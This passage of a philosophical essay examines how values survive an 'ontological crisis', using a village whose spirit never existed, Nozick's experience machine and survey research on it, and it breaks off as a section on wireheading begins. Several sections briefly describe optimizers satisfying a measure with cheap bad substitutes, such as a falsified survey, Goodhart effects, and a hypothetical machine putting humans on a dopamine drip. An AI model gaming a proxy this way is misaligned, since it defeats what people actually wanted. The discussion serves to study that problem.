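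The villagers can likewise define the role by a longer list of effects, and a detailed enough list might exclude both the sedative and the falsified survey. But if they listed every effect, only a perfect duplicate of the original would qualify, and they would be unlikely to find one.

### What the substitutes lack

When the original exists, it is easy to see that a substitute can fill its role and still lack what the valuer cared about. Elwell, in *Merton on Structural Functionalism*, repeats Merton's observation that Americans marry on the basis of romantic love, but that parents could also choose the spouse, or marriage could be an economic alliance. Each gives people a way to find a spouse, but someone in love would not be satisfied to hear that their parents had found another suitable candidate. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that someone who wants their friends to be happy would not normally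 be content to deceive themselves into believing that their friends are happy.

The spirit is a harder case, because one can argue that nothing real is lost when the original never existed. The villagers had clean water, calm, one another's company and the feeling of being favoured, but never the spirit's favour itself. If a simulation restored that feeling and everything else stayed the same, they would have everything they ever had.

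This is a good reply about the simulation, but it doesn't defend the sedative or the falsified survey. The clean water and the company at the yearly gathering were real. The villagers can lose both, and a plan that gives them up for a higher score takes away something they had and wanted.

Even with the simulation, the reply compares the villagers' situation with what they had, not with what they wanted. Pärnpuu gives the example of a system whose goal is to find someone's sister, when that person has no sister. If the system hired an actress to play her, the person would not have lost a sister, but they would not have found one either, and they would now also have a false belief. A system that told them there was nobody to find would have served them better.

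However, if we judge substitutes by what the villagers wanted, treated water falls short too, because clean water is not a spirit's favour. No substitute can supply that favour, so its absence cannot explain why the villagers should accept the treated water and reject the simulation. The reason must be something else, such as the real effects of each plan or whether it leaves the villagers with a true picture of their situation. The premise is still true, but in the spirit's case it rests more on these things than on the missing favour.

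### Finding the cheap substitutes

A village council is a weak optimizer. It will discuss only a few plans, and perhaps nobody will think of putting a sedative in the water, or dare to suggest it. The council may also have underestimated some of the costs, such as losing people's trust if they found out about the false survey. The treated water would come first if the council put the cost of falsifying the survey above 5 and the cost of the sedative above 4.

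There is nevertheless a general reason to expect bad substitutes to require few resources. Producing the effects on a list never has to take more resources than producing those effects plus some others, because any method that produces them all also produces the ones on the list. If the others require extra resources, an optimizer saves by leaving them out. A wider search is more likely to find such a saving, and it can't make the best available result worse.

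Sometimes the unlisted effects take no extra effort to produce. People who gather to calm their nerves also get to know one another, and a council that has decided to hold a gathering saves no effort by preventing this. But it might still find a plan that produces the same calm without a gathering.

Pärnpuu describes an extreme case in which a machine instructed to make humans happy puts all of them on a continuous dopamine drip. He calls it "perverse instantiation" when a system pursues a goal so rigidly that the result is undesirable. The example is imaginary, so it isn't evidence of how often such things would happen. That depends on how widely a system searches and how much its list leaves out. The most direct evidence comes from Goodhart effects, in which optimizing a measure weakens its link to what people wanted it to track.

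### Whether the value survives

People are often glad to accept a substitute. In an example from Arbital, someone asks for orange juice, you know there is none in the refrigerator, and the question is whether you should bring lemonade instead. Many thirsty people would say yes. So a translation has not necessarily failed just because the substitute differs from the original.

One test is whether the valuer would reject the result. Yudkowsky considers a version of this test for a superintelligence that has to work out what people would want if they knew more. It could do this in several ways, and one person could look at the results and report whether any of them was horrifying. Yudkowsky's counterargument is that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to see how little people in the future would think of a glorious death in battle, and relying on their horror would then have led to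 the option that we now see as wrong. The villagers' horror at the sedative might be no more reliable.

Comparing rankings gives a better test. Discovering that there is no spirit leaves most of the world unchanged, and the villagers' old values, V, still rank many things in it. If V(a) > V(b) for two such things, then V′ should also rank a above b. Suppose the villagers have always preferred clean water to dirty water and true reports to false ones. The council's calculation ranks dirty water with a sedative above clean water, and a false report above both, so it fails the test whether or not anyone is horrified. A translation that gave a and b the same value would also fail, which is why the weak version of the objection has some force too.

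A defender might answer that some of the old rankings depended on the mistake. If the villagers preferred clean water only because dirt offended the spirit, a translation that dropped this preference might correct their mistake. This may be true of some of their customs, but it is a poor defence of the sedative, because the villagers also have ordinary reasons for not wanting to be ill.

The test yields no result where the old values don't apply. Under V, the spirit's favour was better than its displeasure, but the villagers never had to ask whether simulated favour was better than none. The objection is therefore stronger against the sedative and the falsified survey than against the simulation.

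### Three kinds of substitute

Before the discovery, the villagers believed in a chain of events. The spirit is pleased, a villager experiences its favour, the experience calms the villager, and the villager reports feeling calm in the survey. An unwanted substitute can enter this chain at three points.

A simulated experience, which the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine could provide, gives the villager the sense of a pleased spirit without any spirit, and the calm and the survey answer follow as before. Pleasure or reward enters later in the chain, as when the sedative produces a good feeling directly, without any experience of being favoured. A proxy signal enters at the end, as when the falsified survey records that people are calm though nobody feels any different.

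If the council describes the role only by the survey's result, the falsified survey, the sedative and the simulation all qualify. If it describes the role by how people really feel, only the falsified survey fails. Requiring an experience of being in someone's favour also excludes an ordinary sedative, but not the simulation. To exclude the simulation, the council would have to require something outside the villagers' minds, and it isn't obvious what that should be when there is no spirit.

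## Simulated experience as the substitute: Nozick's experience machine

Philosophers usually approach the question of whether people want anything besides experiences by imagining a device that supplies experiences and nothing else.

### Two versions of the machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could give people any experience they wanted by stimulating their brains. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but you would think and feel that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

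Nozick tried to rule out irrelevant reasons for refusing to plug in. You don't have to stay outside to look after other people, because they can plug in too. You may feel some distress before the machine starts, but a lifetime of bliss would far outweigh it.

Nozick revised the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). You now enter the machine for the rest of your life. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide it, and if you want some uncertainty, a random device can choose among experiences you have selected. Nozick also made the question more precise. He asked whether life on the machine would be the very best life, or tied for best, rather than whether it would be better than a life of torture. It should be best or tied for best if all that matters is how a life feels from the inside.

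The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers the later version of the thought experiment. People might refuse the earlier machine only because coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a worry about how their lives would feel.

### Nozick's reasons for refusing

Nozick expected most people to refuse, as most participants in later surveys did. In 1974 he gave three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, people want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor unkind, so Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide." Third, the machine confines people to a world made by other people, and many want to stay open to contact with something deeper.

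He then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever kind of person you wanted to be. You could use it to become brave and then plug into the experience machine, but Nozick was sure that nobody would. A result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He found it most disturbing that all these machines live people's lives for them. He suggested that people may want to live their own lives, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

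Nozick's 1989 discussion includes a case without a machine. A man is proud of his art, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it. His wife is secretly unfaithful and his children detest him. He never finds out, and he is happy. Few of us would want our children to have such a life, however good it felt. The man wants his children to love him, not just to enjoy believing it, and he is happy because he thinks they do.

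Nozick left room for some uses of the machine, since a short spell on it might teach you something or just be pleasant. He also thought the machine might be less objectionable if everyone floated in the same tank and shared one illusion, though he still objected to that.

### From refusal to a theory of well-being

Many philosophers have used the machine to argue against mental-state theories of well-being, which say that only how a life feels from the inside makes it good or bad for the person living it. The best known is hedonism, which says that only pleasure and pain count. Kraut (2024) defends a different theory, which recognizes many goods but holds that all of them are experiences. The machine is a problem for every such theory because it can provide whichever experiences the theory counts as good.

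Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, sets out the usual argument roughly as follows:

1. If some mental-state theory is true, most people who consider the machine will want to use it.
2. Most people do not want to use it.
3. Therefore no mental-state theory is true.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but people don't always want what is best for them, so a mental-state theory could be true even if everyone refused to plug in. Hawkins would refuse because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and an assurance that they would be fine would be little comfort. She also thinks she would want to know about them whether or not knowing was good for her. We can't solve this problem by counting only people who refuse for their own good, because we would need a theory of well-being to identify them.

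Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, found an ambiguity in Nozick's wording. Nozick starts from the fact that we care about more than how our lives feel, infers that more than this matters, and concludes that there is more to a good life than feeling happy. But "matters" can mean that we care about something or that it is good for us, and the argument works only if it means both.

Nozick's defenders need a premise that connects what people want with what is good for them, and Silverstein considers several. A good life can't simply consist in getting what you want, because people often get what they most wanted and end up worse off. Nor is it enough that nearly everyone wants something, because nearly everyone wants to be rich and some people live well without being rich. A third option is to rely on what nearly everyone wants for its own sake. Against this, Silverstein imagines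 a world where tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. The smokers get no pleasure from it, neglect everything else and refuse a cure, and it is hard to believe that smoking is good for them.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs the argument without inferring anything from people's wants:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
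2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

On this reading, Nozick's question about whether you would plug in is only meant to help you see that plugging in wouldn't be best for you. You could instead ask whether plugging into a machine that never breaks down would be best for a stranger. That question avoids Hawkins's objection, but Nozick doesn't argue that plugging in would not be best, and relies on readers to find it obvious.

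Bramble also discusses hedonists who deny that their theory recommends the machine. Fred Feldman, for example, has suggested a version of hedonism on which a pleasure adds more to your well-being if you take it in something true, so pleasures on the machine would count for less. But such a theory is no longer concerned only with how life feels from the inside.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most convincing form of the argument is an inference to the best explanation. Many people value contact with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it really is valuable for its own sake. This is compatible with people sometimes being wrong about what is good for them. But the argument is good only if nothing else explains equally well why people refuse to plug into the machine.

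### Other explanations for the refusal

Silverstein proposes that happiness itself explains why people refuse the machine. He draws on a theory from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton about how people acquire desires. A desire gets stronger when acting on it makes people happy and weaker when doing so makes them unhappy. Someone who studies philosophy because they enjoy it may come to want to study it for its own sake, and may continue for a while after they stop enjoying it.

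People could come to want contact with reality in the same way. Being deceived nearly always ends in suffering, so they learn to want the truth, and eventually they want it for its own sake. They also learn not to aim only at happiness, because people who do tend not to become happy. These desires serve them well in ordinary life. The machine is a rare case in which they would lead people away from happiness, so Silverstein thinks our intuitions about it are unreliable. He concludes that our lives would be better for us on the machine. He even thinks the history of our desires supports hedonism, because they all trace back to happiness.

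Sotala's theory of human values includes a rule that reclassifies concepts by reward. Without his safeguard against wireheading, this rule would favour the experience machine, for much the same reasons as Silverstein gives.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein has to assume people are motivated only by pleasure, when their refusal to enter the machine suggests they are not. This isn't quite fair to him, because his account allows people to want many other things for their own sake, even though happiness shapes what they want.

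Bramble's objections are more serious. He asks why wanting contact with reality for myself would make me feel that it is good for other people too. He also asks which intuitions about well-being we can still trust if our desires distort them. Bramble, himself a hedonist, doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake, but he still finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best.

The argument for hedonism from the history of our desires also seems weak. A teacher's praise may have first made a pupil love mathematics, but it doesn't follow that praise is what is good about mathematics.

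Bramble also describes Roger Crisp's suggestion that evolution explains the intuition. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment for its own sake became better hunters and won food and status. This explanation faces the same question about which intuitions remain trustworthy.

People might also refuse the machine because they are attached to their present lives. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being*, imagines an offer of an extremely happy and productive life that would also make other people happier, on the condition that you leave your home, family and friends and never see them again. Most people would refuse, although the new life would be entirely real. Psychologists call a general preference for what one already has "status quo bias".

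People might also refuse because they judge lives by standards other than well-being. Silverstein points out that a life on the machine could be good for the person living it and still be unattractive, or unworthy of a human being. The title of Kreuder's (2023) response to Nozick, *The Good Life and the Life That's Good for You*, draws a similar distinction. If a life can be good for the person living it without being a good life, then someone who says that life on the machine is not a good life may not be saying anything about well-being.

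Hawkins tries to remove these distractions with a comparison adapted from Crisp. Molly and Polly are identical twins. Molly has a wonderful life in the real world and dies at 100. Polly goes into an experience machine just after birth, has exactly the same experiences as Molly and dies equally content. If a mental-state theory is true, their lives are equally good. Nobody has to choose whether to plug in, so fear of a malfunction or attachment to one's present life cannot explain why Molly's life might seem better. But Bramble thinks the comparison makes a weaker argument. He finds it much easier to believe that the twins are equally well off than that someone halfway through a normal life would do best to plug in.

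Philosophers who treated the experience machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism were therefore too confident. The thought experiment still counts against mental-state theories for anyone who thinks Molly has the better life and finds the other explanations for that judgement unconvincing.

### The inner and outer roles of a friend

The substitutability objection requires a much weaker claim than this, namely that people care about something besides their experiences. Silverstein accepts that Nozick has shown this much. (Feldman thinks the 1974 text makes only this psychological point, though Bramble disagrees.) The weaker claim is enough because function-based translation is supposed to preserve what someone values, and people can value things that are not good for them. Even if hedonism is true, someone who wants a friend and gets only the experience of having one has not got what they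 wanted.

Part of a friend's role is inside your mind. You enjoy the friend's company, feel less lonely and feel understood. The friend also really does understand you, notices when you are ill, and is better off for knowing you, and this part of the role is outside your mind. The experience machine fills the inner part as well as any friend could, but none of the outer part. With achievement, too, it gives you the absorption and pride of writing a novel without producing a novel that anyone could read.

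If a purely function-based translation describes the friend only by felt effects, it must give the same value to the machine, which produces the same effects. If the description also includes what the friend does outside your mind, the machine is no longer a substitute. So people's refusal to plug in is evidence against describing roles only by felt effects, not against every function-based translation.

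Adding effects in the outside world may not be enough. Suppose we combine the experience machine with Nozick's result machine. Your friend gets all the help you would have given, your novel appears in the shops, and you experience doing it all. Many people would still feel that something was missing, because they would not have helped anyone or written anything. Theunissen (2023), in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, defends this difference between doing something and having the experience of doing it, against Kraut. A function-based translation could allow for this difference by requiring that the person's own efforts produce the results, but then the description has to cover how effects come about as well as which effects there are.

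Someone has to decide what goes into the description, and it seems natural to base it on what the valuer wants. Many philosophers who reject hedonism likewise think that how well your life goes depends on whether you get what you want. They say the machine is bad for most people because most people want contact with reality. Bramble doubts this explanation. A few people say they would gladly plug in, and on a desire-based theory the machine might well be best for them, but we tend to think they are making a mistake. Nozick also rejected the desire-based explanation. He thought contact with reality was important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important.

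This is a serious problem for desire-based theories of well-being, but a smaller one for translation. If one of the villagers only ever cared about feeling favoured, a simulation that produced that feeling would preserve what they valued. Nozick might think the feeling a poor thing to value, but the translation would still be accurate.

### When there is no original to return to

Someone who turns down Nozick's machine can keep seeing their real friends, but the villagers cannot have the spirit's favour whatever they choose. If they refuse the simulation, they will have treated water and a yearly gathering instead, which are also replacements. They therefore can't choose between the replacements by reasoning that a real friend is better than an imitation.

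What the intuition still supports depends on why Polly's life seems worse than Molly's. Hawkins distinguishes two possible reasons. The first is that what actually happens matters. If both twins want to visit Japan, Molly goes there, while Polly only has experiences like those of a visitor. The second is that knowledge matters, and most of Polly's beliefs about her life are false.

Hawkins separates the two by comparing lives that are the same except that a desire is satisfied or frustrated, and the person does or doesn't know which. Applied to the villagers' wish for the spirit's favour, her comparison looks like this:

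| Is the wish satisfied? | Do they know? | When this is the villagers' situation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Before the discovery, or on a machine that makes them forget it |
| No | Yes | After the discovery |
| Yes | No | Never |
| Yes | Yes | Never |

If only the satisfaction of desires matters, then as far as this wish is concerned, the villagers were no better or worse off before the discovery than after it, and they would lose nothing by going onto the machine. If knowledge matters in itself, the discovery made them better off in one way, and the machine would undo that improvement. So with the spirit's favour, unlike with friendship, the objection to the machine has to rest on something like the value of knowing the truth.

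A lifetime on the machine would also take away things the villagers really have. They would only seem to meet their neighbours. But this objection wouldn't apply to a simulation that lasted an hour a week.

Nozick's remarks about emotions help more with the shorter simulation. He thought people want their important emotions to fit the facts. Someone who believes in a simulated spirit and feels favoured by it is mistaken, while someone who feels grateful to the neighbours for keeping the pool clean is not. This gives the villagers a reason to prefer one another's good opinion to a simulated spirit's, though neither is what they originally wanted. But this reason belongs in h, the part of a translated value that doesn't depend on the role, because it doesn't come from anything the spirit did.

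Its weight depends on the villagers. An old man who has confided in the spirit every evening for sixty years might prefer to forget the discovery, and other people's refusal to plug into the machine doesn't show that he is wrong about what he values. Others might enjoy a simulation while knowing what it was, as people enjoy a play. That would deceive nobody, and Nozick had no objection to using the machine for a while.

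The inner role may still matter. In Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, the main motivation for hedonism is the "experience requirement", the principle that something can benefit or harm you only if it affects your experiences. Hawkins points out that people can reject mental-state theories and still accept such a requirement. For example, they might hold that what actually happens is valuable for you, but only if you know about it.

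On that view, a good replacement for the spirit's favour would have to fill both the inner and the outer role. Suppose the village council paid someone to think well of every villager in secret. Someone would really favour the villagers, but it would do them no good because they would never find out. The simulation has the opposite fault, since the villagers would feel favoured when nobody favoured them.

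### Whether a simulated spirit could be real

So far we have assumed that a simulation contains nothing real of the kind people want. Nozick set aside whether the machine's experiences might themselves make up a real world. David Chalmers takes up this question for virtual reality in *Reality+* (2022). He argues that virtual objects are real objects, made of digital processes in a computer, and that people can live valuable lives among them. A post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog is more dismissive of Nozick's example. According to the post, it is hard to see why being in the real world matters, and the better question is what besides pleasure might increase well-being, in a real world or a virtual one.

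Chalmers's view does not remove every objection to Nozick's machine. Its users select their experiences in advance, so they have little left to decide once they are inside, and the friends they seem to make there are not people. In a shared virtual world, people can make decisions, build things and become friends with one another, which is much of what Nozick thought people wanted to do. Bramble describes a machine between these two, which gives people better options than they would otherwise seem to have and lets them choose.

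If Chalmers is right, a virtual spring is real, though the villagers can't drink from it. But they wanted someone to be pleased with them, and a program that displays a smiling spirit doesn't provide that, even if the program is real. A simulated spirit that had a mind of its own and really was pleased with them would be closer to what they wanted than treated water, but its favour would come from someone new, who had never known their grandparents.

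## What surveys and choice experiments found about the experience machine

Nozick predicted that most people would refuse his machine, and for decades philosophers mostly accepted this without testing it. Since about 2010, researchers have presented the choice to students, philosophers and paid online participants. Most people refuse Nozick's version, but many more accept when researchers change details that should make no difference to someone who simply wants contact with reality.

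### Refusing Nozick's machine

In August 2012 Dan Weijers, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, handed out survey sheets in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each sheet described one of seven experience machines. Weijers reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of the 79 students (84%) who read Nozick's 1974 version preferred reality. The marketing and philosophy students' answers did not differ significantly.

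Weijers also asked the students for their reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused ignored something Nozick had stipulated, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Weijers thought another 10%, who called the machine scary or unnatural, had added something to the story. The encyclopedia describes this as unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

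Some students wrote that they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told his readers to ignore such responsibilities. These answers are mistakes in the debate about well-being, but they still count for the substitutability objection, because a student who refuses the machine for their family's sake cares about something besides their own experiences.

Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether philosophers follow the instructions better than laypeople, as some philosophers had hoped, and found little difference. According to the encyclopedia, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality ignored a stipulation or added something to the story, compared with 39% of laypeople. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the machine, though slightly less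 so than the laypeople.

### Learning that you are already in a machine

Status quo bias could make people refuse the machine even if they didn't care about reality, because plugging in means giving up the life they know. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes evidence for this bias. In one experiment, students who filled in a survey received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% took the chance to swap. In another study, researchers offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability and marked one as the customer's current service. Among customers with reliable, expensive power, 60% chose to keep it, as did 58% of those with cheaper, less reliable power. Only 6% of each group chose what the other group had.

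The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a reversal test to detect this bias. For the experience machine, the test is to have people imagine that they already live in the machine and ask whether they would leave it for reality. People who refuse Nozick's machine because they want reality should choose to leave, and people who only want to keep what they have should choose to stay. Adam Kolber had already suggested this question in 1994.

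In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in an experience machine because its operators had mistaken them for someone else. They could return to their real lives, or stay and have the operators erase their memory of learning this. De Brigard wrote four versions of the scenario and gave each to about 24 students.

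When De Brigard told the students that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% stayed. The students split about as evenly when he told them nothing about their real life. When he added that it was not at all like the life they had experienced so far, 59% stayed.

The prison result is unsurprising, but the Monaco result is hard to explain if people mainly want reality and pleasure, because life in Monaco offers plenty of both. De Brigard concluded that many students preferred the life they knew. But his samples were very small. In a group of 24, the gap between 50% and 59% is about two people.

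Basil Smith criticised the samples in 2011 and offered another explanation. Anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone they know, and it is not irrational to want to keep particular people and places. Smith ran a similar survey with people from two countries and more varied backgrounds. He emphasised to participants that leaving the machine would mean starting a new life in reality, and 71% chose to stay.

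De Brigard's story is itself an ontological crisis, since the students imagine discovering that their friends, as they understood them, never existed. At least half choose to keep the simulated friends, so it seems doubtful that hardly anyone would accept a simulation of the village's spirit.

But these choices do not show that people would accept anything that fills the same role. Someone who stays in the machine to keep familiar friends might refuse to move to a second machine with different friends who were just as enjoyable. The students who kept their mugs also preferred what they had to an alternative. Whether or not such preferences are rational, a translation based only on function would lose them, because they are preferences for one thing over others that fill the same role.

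### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's reversal is also biased, because it makes the machine the status quo. Weijers tried to write a scenario that favoured neither side. He changed Nozick's story in three steps and gave each version to different students.

To remove several distractions, he first asked the students to imagine that they had already tried a machine and knew that life inside felt real, with difficult moments as well as pleasant ones. This raised the share who would plug in from 16% to about 32%. Next he asked what a stranger called Boris should do, which added 12 percentage points. In the last version, Boris has just learnt that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. This added about 12 more points.

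Weijers asked 77 students whether it would be best for an imagined man, Boris, to live permanently in an experience machine or in reality, considering only Boris's own interests. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones had happened in reality. Whichever he chose, he would forget making the choice and believe he was in reality. About 55% of the students chose the machine.

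An earlier run in 2011 gave a similar result, with 75 of 124 students (60%) choosing the machine. In that version people in the machine still made their own decisions, whereas in the 2012 version they only felt as if they did. The small difference between the two results could be due to chance. Weijers concluded that his final scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories of well-being.

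In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) later asked 140 online participants in the United States whether they themselves would enter an experience machine permanently and never meet a real person again. He found that 42% would. People who were interested in virtual reality, or who had often felt depressed in the past week, were more likely to accept. Weijers warned that some of these links may be due to chance, because he tested many such factors without correcting for their number.

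A second group of 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and could not be contacted. The participants could stay in reality without them or experience the company of simulated, improved versions of them. This time 68% accepted. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) took this as evidence that people care more about continuing their relationships, even if only in experience, than about reality.

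Another possible explanation is that many people in the first group refused because they wanted their real friends, whom the second group could not have, just as the villagers can't have the spirit's favour. But the villagers still have one another, whereas Weijers's participants would have had to find new friends.

### When both lives are equally happy

Boris's life in the machine would be much more enjoyable than his life in reality. Someone could therefore choose the machine for him and still believe that reality is good in itself, if they thought a large gain in pleasure mattered more. Rowland, in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* (2017), calls this view Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism and argues that many people hold it. De Brigard's results fit this view well, since 87% preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco.

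Rowland rewrote the story to test whether people care about reality when choosing it doesn't mean giving up pleasure. In the new version, Boris would be equally happy in either life. Half his best experiences had happened in the machine and half in reality. The machine would never break down, and both lives would be the same length. Rowland recruited 81 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 73 of them (90%) chose reality. Judging by their explanations, seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

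Rowland concluded that De Brigard and Weijers had not successfully defended hedonism against Nozick's objection. If only pleasure matters, Boris has no reason to prefer either of two equally pleasant lives, but nearly everyone preferred reality.

Participants had no option to say that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. A referee had raised the same point before Rowland's paper was published, and Rowland replied in a footnote that only one of the 73 participants said they would have chosen that option. People who saw no difference should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

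The encyclopedia's other objection is harder to answer. If you think there is even a 1% chance that reality is good in itself, and you give up nothing by choosing it, you should choose it. So a person who is almost certain that hedonism is true would still choose reality for Boris. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) discuss this difficulty in *Freebie Problem*. The name refers to getting reality without giving anything up.

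This weakens Rowland's case against hedonism more than it helps function-based translation. A translation that describes a life only by how it feels must give Boris's two lives the same value. Rowland's participants did not treat them as equal, and most explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself, which doesn't sound like hedging.

We can combine Rowland's and Weijers's results using the earlier formula for a translated value, V′(y) = g(r(y)) + h(y). Suppose r covers only how a life feels. When both lives feel equally good, the choice depends on h, and nearly everyone chooses reality. When the machine feels much better, about half choose the machine. We would expect these results if h is higher for reality for most people, but for about half of them the difference is smaller than the value of the extra pleasure. The comparison is rough because Weijers surveyed students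 and Rowland surveyed online workers.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, gives a similar explanation of why the surveys seem to disagree. He argues that respondents weigh what a person would gain and lose from each option, rather than directly reporting what they find valuable. If so, we should expect their answers to change when the gains and losses do. He also objects to offering only two answers, because respondents cannot say that they don't know, that the choice was difficult or that they are unsure of their answer.

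His account works less well for changes that don't seem to affect the gains and losses. Löhr notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. They may be inconsistent, or they may assume that the stranger has less to lose.

### Pills and pure pleasure

In *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), Hindriks and Douven compared the machine with less artificial ways of getting experiences, including a pill that gives pleasurable ones. Only 29% of participants accepted the machine in a short version of Nozick's scenario, while 53% accepted the pill.

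The difference may arise partly because people are used to pills. But the pill also leaves much more of a person's life intact. It changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so they still see their real friends and do their real jobs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats it as a different thought experiment, about whether feelings should suit the situation. In the village, the pill is more like the sedative than the simulated spirit.

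Hindriks and Douven also described a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. Someone could accept it to become a better friend or novelist, so accepting it would not show that they would be satisfied with the experience alone.

Kelly Inglis's 2021 study removed the simulated world from the thought experiment. She described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high, like that of heroin. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and 5.3% said yes.

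This suggests that people who accept Nozick's machine want more from it than pleasure, such as the experience of having friends and doing things. But Inglis asked about the future of the whole world, and people may reject such a future on moral grounds even if they would accept the machine for themselves. Some may also have imagined that constant pleasure would be boring or disgusting.

### Paying for a difference nobody will notice

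The economists Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte studied the same question without a machine by asking people to choose for somebody else. They did this because economists' usual method, judging what is good for people by what they choose for themselves, fails for differences that people never learn about. People who choose for themselves know what they chose.

*Red or Blue Pill?* (2023), the public registration of the experiment, describes its design. A person referred to as Alex will receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Alvin Roth. The books contain either original handwritten notes from the two economists to Alex or fake notes, and Alex strictly prefers the originals. Nobody can tell the two apart once he has them. Alex will also get a surprise cash bonus.

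Each participant makes twelve choices between the original notes and the fakes. In ten of these, Alex gets extra money with the fakes, from $1 to $50. The point at which a participant switches to the fakes shows how much of Alex's money they would give up for him to have the originals. Participants make the twelve choices twice, once for the case in which Alex will learn which notes he got and once for the case in which he never will.

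Someone who thinks only Alex's beliefs matter should pay nothing for the originals when he won't find out, while someone who thinks only the facts matter should pay the same whether or not he will. Arrieta and Bolte planned to recruit 1,500 people online and tell some of them how likely Alex thought he was to have the originals.

*What You Don't Know May Hurt You* reports that 42% of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29% cared about both his beliefs and the facts. So about 71% gave some weight to a difference Alex would never experience. The average participant also valued accurate beliefs.

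This evidence avoids several problems with the surveys. Participants don't have to imagine an unfamiliar technology or give up their own lives. Alex usually loses money by getting the original notes, so they aren't free. The fake notes are also closer to an exact substitute than most experience machines are, since they give Alex the same experience as the originals if he never finds out.

The design assumes that people choose for Alex as they would for themselves. Some participants may have paid for the originals because they disliked deceiving him, whether or not they thought the originals would make him better off. The result would then be weaker evidence about welfare, but it would still show that they cared about more than Alex's experiences.

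De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine. He adds the example of Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. Those users, however, know it is virtual and meet other real people there, so they keep much of what Nozick's machine would take away. De Brigard is right that refusing the machine is weak evidence on its own. But his chapter's title overstates the case, given how many of Arrieta and Bolte's participants cared about the real notes.

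### How many people accept a felt equivalent

Between about 10% and about 70% of people accept a simulated life, depending on the alternative and on how much better the simulation feels. This range excludes De Brigard's prison version.

| Study | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* | Boris; both lives equally happy | 10% |
| Weijers, students | Nozick's 1974 machine | 16% |
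| Hindriks and Douven | A short version of Nozick's machine | 29% |
| Weijers, online | A machine the participant has already tried | 42% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or be rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, students | Boris; the machine much more enjoyable | 55% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or start an unfamiliar life | 59% |
| Weijers, online | Family and friends already in machines | 68% |
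| Smith | Stay in the machine or start again in reality | 71% |

Participants are most likely to accept the machine when they can no longer be with the people they care about in reality. Refusals of Nozick's original machine are therefore a poor guide to whether the villagers would accept a simulated spirit, and some of them probably would. Rowland's result suggests that most would still prefer something real if it made them equally happy, but treated water and a yearly gathering may not comfort them as much as the spirit's favour did.

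Most of these surveys also tell people to ignore the effects on family, friends and society. This makes sense for studying well-being, but a translation of someone's values has to include what they want for other people. A mother who agrees that the machine would be best for her may still refuse it for her children's sake, and a translation of her values would be wrong if it implied that she should enter.

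A majority also can't settle what a particular person values. If the council gave every villager a simulation because 55% of students had chosen the machine for Boris, it would be overruling anyone who wanted something else. A majority is no better as a guide to what is good for people, since most of them could be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most people may one day stop preferring reality as virtual reality becomes more familiar, and it would be strange if that change alone made reality less valuable.

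## Pleasure and reward signals as the substitute: wireheading

Unlike a simulated spirit, the sedative would give the villagers only a good feeling. That feeling could preserve something they valued only if they wanted the feeling of having the spirit's favour rather than the favour itself.

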